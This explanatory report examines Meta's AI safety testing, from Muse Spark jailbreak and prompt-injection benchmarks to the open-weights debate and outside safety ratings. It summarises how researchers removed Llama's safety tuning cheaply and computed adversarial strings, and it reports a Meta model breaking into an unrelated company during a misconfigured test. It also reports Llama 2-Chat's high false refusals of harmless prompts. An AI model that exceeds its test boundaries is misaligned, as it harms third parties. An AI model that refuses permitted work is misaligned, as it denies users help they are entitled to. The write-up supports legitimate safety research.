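The cybersecurity rating reflected an increase in ability. On Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, the success rate rose from 65.4% for Muse Spark 1.0 to 92.9% for 1.1. But the new model solved less than 1% of the tasks in two harder tests, ExploitGym and CyScenarioBench, where OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved 14.8% and 26.0%. Meta's refusal to rule out high risk therefore looks fairly cautious. Muse Spark 1.1 also improved at using biological design tools, averaging 55.2, up from 39.2 for its predecessor.

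Meta's safeguards included training the model to refuse dangerous requests, measures to deter people who kept trying, and analysis of users' activity over long periods. The model refused 97.7% of the requests in BioTIER, a biological test, and 99.8% of those in a test on chemical agents. Meta also gave a small group of outside users access before the full launch.

Meta did not publish the full set of safeguards because it said this would weaken them. That is a sensible reason, but it leaves outsiders with little means of checking whether the safeguards reduced the risk from "high" to "moderate or lower", as the release required. Biosecurity consultants and outside red-teamers helped with parts of the work, but Meta wrote the thresholds, ran most of the tests and decided whether the safeguards were good enough.

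The framework also wouldn't have prevented the chatbot scandal, because a chatbot that flirts with a 13-year-old doesn't contribute to any of the catastrophes the framework covers. Meta wrote that it had tested Muse Spark separately against its long-standing policies, including those on child safety. Those tests can't catch harmful behavior if the policies allow it, as the 2025 standards did.

### Attack success rates for Muse Spark 1.1

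In the evaluation report, Meta gave much more detail about attacks than it had for Llama 4. Lower is better for both attack success and false refusals (refusals of harmless requests).

| Test | Muse Spark 1.0 | Muse Spark 1.1 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StrongREJECT v2, attack success | 25.2% | 0.5% | 0.5% | 4.5% | 51.0% |
| AgentDojo, attack success | 11.9% | 0.7% | 1.2% | 0.5% | 3.3% |
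| GraySwan ART, attack success | 6.1% | 0.3% | 0.8% | 0.1% | 1.0% |
| AgentHarm, attack success | Not given | 3.4% | 1.5% | 0.0% | 20.4% |
| AgentHarm harmless tasks, false refusals | Not given | 16.5% | 21.6% | 37.5% | 5.7% |
| OR-Bench, false refusals | 8.0% | 4.8% | 6.7% | 3.3% | 2.5% |

The jailbreaks in the StrongREJECT v2 test worked about one time in four against Muse Spark 1.0 and one time in 200 against 1.1. AgentDojo and GraySwan ART test prompt injection. The GraySwan result is particularly helpful because it came from outside red-teamers and is consistent with the large improvement in the other tests.

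Meta ran these tests without filters or other system-level safeguards, so the improvement must have come from the model. The model doesn't seem to have lowered its attack success rate by refusing almost everything, because false refusals on OR-Bench, a test of harmless requests that can look harmful, fell from 8.0% to 4.8% at the same time.

The trade-off is clearer for agents. AgentHarm tests models with tools on harmful tasks, and on harmless ones for comparison. Muse Spark 1.1 refused 16.5% of the harmless tasks. Claude Opus 4.8 completed none of the harmful tasks but refused more than a third of the harmless ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused few harmless tasks but carried out a fifth of the harmful ones. Muse Spark 1.1 is between them. Which of the three is best depends on how much damage the agent could do.

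Meta judged violations by its own content policy, so comparisons with rivals need some care. On a test of requests for help with cyberattacks, the attack success rate was 2.8% for Muse Spark 1.1, 39.1% for GPT-5.5 and 42.5% for Claude Opus 4.8. Some of that gap probably reflects disagreement about which security questions a model should answer. Muse Spark 1.1 also wrongly refused 5.7% of the harmless requests in this test, compared with 1.3% for GPT-5.5 and 2.2% for Claude.

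In April 2026 Meta announced that its tests of Muse Spark 1.0 "demonstrate strong safeguards across all the risk categories we measured", but three months later it published a test in which a quarter of jailbreaks against the model worked. Both can be true because the April product had filters around the model and Meta may not have run this particular test by then. Still, the public used the weaker model for three months, so these weaknesses led to a better successor but did not delay the release of Muse Spark 1.0.

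### Irregular's test and the Muse agent

Testing can itself cause harm if a model has real tools and the tester makes a mistake. A disclosure in August 2026 revealed that, during a hacking evaluation, a Meta model had broken into the service of a company that had nothing to do with the test. Such tests require a model to attack something, so their safety depends on barriers that keep the attack inside the test environment. Those barriers failed after Irregular, an outside company that evaluates AI models, misconfigured the test.

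Meta designed its next major product, Muse, on the assumption that the model would sometimes fail. Muse, launched on September 8, 2026, is a personal agent that can read a user's email, manage a calendar and run programs without supervision. Even a low success rate for prompt injection is a problem for such an agent. The rate for Muse Spark 1.1 on AgentDojo was 0.7%. If each malicious email independently had that chance of taking over an agent, 100 emails would have about a 50% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.993¹⁰⁰).

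*How We Built Safety Into Muse* (Sheasha, 2026) described the defences. Each user's agent works in an isolated section of its own computer in Meta's cloud and never sees the user's real passwords. Separate models check the main model's inputs and outputs for prompt injection and other threats. Everything the agent does in the outside world passes through a program called Sentinel, which the agent can't override. An attacker who takes control of the agent therefore still has to get past the other defences to do much damage.

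Meta's staff had used Muse since early 2026, and Sheasha, a vice-president at Meta Superintelligence Labs, admitted that letting it run unattended "didn't always work out as planned". The company improved it using "agentic red teaming" and reports from security researchers through a private bug bounty, which pays people for finding flaws. Security flaws in Muse nevertheless became known around the time of the launch.

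On launch day Meta opened the bounty to everyone, with rewards of up to $300,000. A successful prompt injection that affects one user can earn up to $130,000. Rewards this large give skilled attackers a reason to report flaws to Meta instead of exploiting them. Because Muse runs on Meta's servers, the company can then fix a reported flaw for every user at once.

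## How have outsiders judged Meta's testing of open-weights models?

The main outside objection is that Meta's red team tests the model as released, but anyone who downloads the weights can retrain the model to stop refusing and run it without filters or other system-level safeguards. Researchers retrained Llama 2 this way in 2023 for less than $200, and open models still had the same weakness in 2026. Meta's best reply is that a model without refusals is dangerous only if it helps people do something they couldn't already do. Recent outside ratings of the company are low, though they depend heavily on what Meta publishes.

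### The LLaMA leak

Meta gave the first LLaMA to approved researchers in February 2023. Within days, anyone could download the full model through BitTorrent, a file-sharing network. On June 6, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, who led the Senate's subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law, wrote to Mark Zuckerberg about the leak.

The senators wrote in their letter (U.S. Senate, 2023) that Meta "appears to have failed to conduct any meaningful risk assessment" before the release. They reported that LLaMA wrote a note in which someone pretends to be a person's son and asks for money, while ChatGPT refused. They also acknowledged that open models let more people find and fix flaws and make it harder for a few companies to dominate AI.

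They asked how Meta had assessed the risk of a leak, how it had chosen the researchers and what it had done since to track misuse. They also asked whether Meta had considered keeping the model on its own servers, and whether it had a rule for deciding that a model was too capable to publish.

The comparison with ChatGPT was a little unfair, because LLaMA was a research model without safety tuning and ChatGPT was a finished product. But the lack of safety tuning also meant Meta was relying on its approval process to keep LLaMA away from scammers, and that process failed within days.

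VentureBeat reported that Zuckerberg would not discuss the letter but said again that Meta was committed to open science in AI. Six weeks after the letter, Meta publicly released Llama 2, this time with safety tuning and an account of its red teaming. Meta first published a rule for withholding models in its Frontier AI Framework of February 2025.

### How cheaply researchers removed the safety tuning

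Llama 2-Chat is the version of Llama 2 that Meta tuned to act as a safe assistant. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) tested the 7-billion-parameter model on 330 harmful requests before and after retraining it on harmful examples. The original model gave harmful answers to 0.3% of the requests. The rate rose to 50% after training on ten examples and to 80% after training on a hundred.

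They also retrained the model on ordinary, harmless instructions and answers, and the rate still rose to about 16%. A business that adapts Llama for customer service could therefore weaken the safety tuning by accident.

Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023) did the same to the largest version, with 70 billion parameters, in *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*. They used a single graphics processor and spent less than $200. The retrained model refused only about 1% of requests on two sets of harmful prompts and kept its general abilities. *BadLlama* (Gade, Lermen and colleagues, 2023) had similar results with the 13-billion-parameter version, also for under $200. The two papers share three researchers, so they aren't fully independent, but Qi and colleagues reached the same conclusion separately.

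More red teaming would probably not have helped. Meta's testers had made Llama 2-Chat better at refusing, but retraining removed the refusals, however good they were. Llama 3 had a more specialised red team but was no harder to alter. Volkov (2024) reported in *Badllama 3* that removing Llama 3's safety tuning took one minute for the 8-billion-parameter version and half an hour for the 70-billion-parameter one.

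Access to the weights also helps people attack a model without retraining it. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes how to use the weights to compute strings of text that bypass a model's refusals. One string worked on 84% of new harmful requests to the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2-Chat, and strings computed on other open models also worked against closed ones, including ChatGPT.

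Retraining can also break the safety tuning of closed models. Qi and colleagues did this to OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo through the company's own retraining service, using ten examples and spending less than 20 cents. But OpenAI can inspect the training examples, check the finished model and close the customer's account, while Meta can do none of this once someone has downloaded Llama.

Work in 2025 and 2026 has made some dangerous knowledge harder to restore, but it hasn't produced safety tuning that lasts. One approach is to remove dangerous material from the training data, so that the model has less to reveal if it stops refusing. In *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, Casper (2025) estimated that resistance to tampering had improved roughly tenfold, but said that current techniques withstood a couple of hundred steps of hostile training at best, which is a short training run.

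In August 2026, researchers at the University of Waterloo and the non-profit FAR.AI reported that they could defeat the built-in safeguards of all 21 popular open-weights models they tested, according to the university's *Tests raise fears open AI models could be ‘used at scale’* (2026).

Most people who want a model without refusals don't have to alter one themselves. Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, listed more than 6,000 that people had altered to remove refusals, up from about 600 in 2024, according to Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026). The count covers only one way of altering a model, probably includes many variants of the same models, and doesn't show how many people use them to do harm.

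### Llama 2-Chat's false refusals

Many people who used Llama 2-Chat for harmless purposes complained that it refused too many requests. It could treat a question about how to "kill" a computer process as a question about murder.

Touvron and colleagues at Meta found false refusals on about 0.05% of ordinary prompts, but on as many as 27% of 210 borderline prompts, which sounded dangerous but were safe. One asked for recipes for "Christmas crack", a sweet.

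Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) tested the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2-Chat with *XSTest*, which has 250 safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones. The model refused 38% of them outright and partly refused another 22%.

The 0.05% and the 38% can both be right because they describe different prompts. Few everyday requests contain alarming words, while the XSTest prompts were all written to cause errors in models that react to such words. The 38% is more fairly compared with Meta's 27%. Differences in the wording of the prompts and in how people scored the answers could explain much of the remaining gap.

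How often a user got a false refusal depended on what share of their prompts were borderline. Meta's figures imply a false refusal rate of about 0.3% if one prompt in 100 was borderline, which most people would barely notice, but about 13.5% for a security engineer half of whose prompts were borderline.

Meta responded to the complaint in August 2023, a few weeks after the release. It advised developers to stop using Llama 2-Chat's default system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a conversation, because the prompt's broad warnings to be careful were causing false refusals.

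Together with the retraining studies, this suggests that the safety tuning burdened honest users and only slightly hindered determined attackers. It still had some value, since many people who might misuse a model will give up if it refuses, and most developers don't want to remove the tuning.

### Meta's case for open weights

Zuckerberg argues for open models partly on the grounds that a handful of companies should not control powerful AI. He made this case in an August 2026 essay, according to Nolan (2026) in *Meta launches new open-weight AI models, as Mark Zuckerberg knocks U.S. ‘restrictions’*. Red teaming can't settle that question. But Meta also argues that openness makes AI safer, and the evidence on Llama bears more directly on that claim.

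Meta argued in its Frontier AI Framework that publishing weights lets outsiders assess a model and improves AI testing in general. The studies of Llama 2-Chat support this, since the researchers didn't need Meta's permission to run them and anyone with the weights could check the results. Zou and colleagues' work on open models also exposed a weakness in closed models that their developers could then try to fix.

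Outside scrutiny is less useful for fixing the open models. Three years of published research on retraining hasn't produced a reliable defence against it. The complaint about false refusals was much easier to resolve because the people affected wanted the fix.

Meta's stronger argument is about added risk. Its framework covers a catastrophe only if it is "net new", meaning that the same kind of attacker could not already cause it at the same scale and cost with existing tools. A Llama model that explains how to pick a lock adds almost no risk beyond that of a web search, even if it never refuses a request.

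None of the retraining studies refutes this. They measured whether a model would answer harmful requests and, in some cases, whether it kept its general abilities, but not whether the answers would help anyone carry out an attack. The uplift tests on Llama 3 came closer to measuring this help and found no significant benefit, though they could have missed a moderate one.

The US government took a similar view in 2024. The NTIA, a Commerce Department agency that advises the president on telecommunications, warned that open weights could help non-experts make chemical or biological weapons, because more people can get the model and copies spread easily. But it found too little evidence to justify restricting open models, so it recommended monitoring the risk instead.

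One problem with Meta's argument is that each open model, once released, becomes one of the existing tools that later models are compared with. If ten models each make an attack slightly easier, each can pass this comparison even though together they make the attack much easier.

The other is that the framework covers only catastrophes. Scam notes like the one in the senators' letter would never count, however many people used Llama to write them. Nor would the harm Casper described, where offenders use open models to generate child sexual abuse images because no moderator can see what they do on their own computers. Those are image models, not Llama, but their misuse shows that open weights can add to a serious harm that is still far below Meta's threshold.

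Meta also points out that it doesn't publish everything. In June 2023, ten days after the senators' letter, it announced Voicebox, a model that could imitate a person's voice from a short recording. It withheld both the model and its code because of the risk of misuse.

Movie Gen, a video generator that Meta announced in October 2024 but did not release, is weaker evidence because Meta might have withheld it even if it had been safe. Chris Cox, the company's chief product officer, said at the time that it was still too expensive and too slow to become a product.

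### Ratings of Meta's safety work

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) ranked Meta fourth of nine companies, with a D+ (1.32, where an A is 4.0). The institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, had seven independent experts grade each company in six areas. It gave them public documents, benchmark scores and answers to a survey, which Meta completed.

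| Area | Meta | Best grade of any company |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | D+ | C+ |
| Current harms | D- | B- |
| Safety frameworks | C- | B- |
| Existential safety | F | D+ |
| Governance and accountability | D+ | B |
| Information sharing | D+ | B+ |

Meta had ranked sixth in the previous edition and received an F, with a score of 0.65, in the first edition in 2024, according to Tom's Guide's *Meta gets an F in first AI safety scorecard*.

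The reviewers noted that Meta had run more internal and external tests than before, but had not tested for manipulation. They praised how it had worked out possible attacks, but criticised its treatment of chemical and biological risks and its undisclosed thresholds. They also objected that Meta had weakened its promise to pause development and that its board had no power over releases. One reviewer cited the New Mexico verdict to explain the grade for current harms.

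No company had run an uplift test on its flagship model in the index. Meta had run one on Llama 3 but not on its newer model, so that model lacked the kind of evidence that best supports Meta's argument about added risk.

The index mostly measures disclosure. The institute warned that it could not verify companies' claims, and that a company that tests badly can be hard to tell from one that says little about its tests. The grade for current harms relies less on disclosure because it also draws on outside benchmarks. That area includes protection against retraining that removes safeguards, but Meta has no separate grade for this because the reviewers graded whole areas.

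The institute stopped collecting evidence on June 3, before Meta published its results for Muse Spark 1.1. In August, Zuckerberg announced that an independent board would approve the safety criteria for model releases and review whether releases met them, according to Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026). That partly addresses the complaint about the board, although the power to review a release does not necessarily include the power to stop it.

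SaferAI, a non-profit that studies risk management, grades companies' published safety frameworks on how they identify risks, set thresholds, reduce risks and assign responsibility. In July 2025 it gave Meta 22%, behind Anthropic at 35% and OpenAI at 33%, and rated all of them weak. That score applies to the framework Meta replaced in April 2026, and SaferAI has since updated its ratings. The grades cover what companies say they will do, so a company could score well for a careful plan and still test its models badly.

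Stanford's *2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, published that December, scores companies on 100 yes-or-no questions about what they disclose, from training data to risks and how people use the model. Meta scored 31, down from 60 in 2024. Stanford had made the questions harder, so the two scores aren't directly comparable, but Meta had also published far less about Llama 4 than about Llama 3. Because the index measures disclosure, a company could score low despite excellent private testing, or earn points by openly describing poor tests.

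### Which Muse models have open weights?

Meta has published the weights of two Muse models. Zuckerberg had signaled a more selective approach in July 2025, writing that Meta would be "careful about what we choose to open-source" (Fortune, 2025). Meta released the first Muse Spark in April 2026 without publishing its weights.

On August 10, 2026, Meta released the weights of Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model trained on the outputs of Muse Spark. Anyone can use and alter it under the Apache 2.0 licence, according to Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026). Meta rated its catastrophic risks "moderate or lower". But in one test, reported in DataNorth's *Meta releases Muse Glimmer*, prompt injections succeeded against it 28.4% of the time, a high rate for a model that Meta designed to act as an agent.

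Muse Spark Open followed on October 15. It has 816 billion parameters and is the open version of Muse Spark 1.2, according to PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026). Meta wrote in *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) that it had given the model additional safety training because of the open release, and that the model met the thresholds in Meta's framework.

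This release is a harder case for Meta's argument than Llama was. Meta judged that the first Muse Spark had probably reached "high risk" for chemical and biological threats before safeguards, and gave Muse Spark 1.1 the same rating. If Muse Spark 1.2 is similar, Meta's rule allows its open release only if the risk stays "moderate or lower" after someone has tried to remove the safeguards. Researchers removed one such safeguard, extra safety training, from Llama 2-Chat.

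Retraining such a large model would cost far more than $200, which should deter some attackers but not a well-funded group. Meta might also have removed dangerous knowledge from the model, or tested copies after trying to strip their safety tuning. It mentioned neither step in the announcement, where it referred readers to the model card for detailed results and promised a full evaluation report "soon".

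The more advanced Muse Wonder remains closed. Kitson reported that Alexandr Wang gave security and performance as reasons for generally not opening the company's best technology. Meta has also released Muse Spark 1.3, a newer version than the one it opened, and in September it would not say whether it would publish the weights for 1.3 (Constantin, 2026, *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*).
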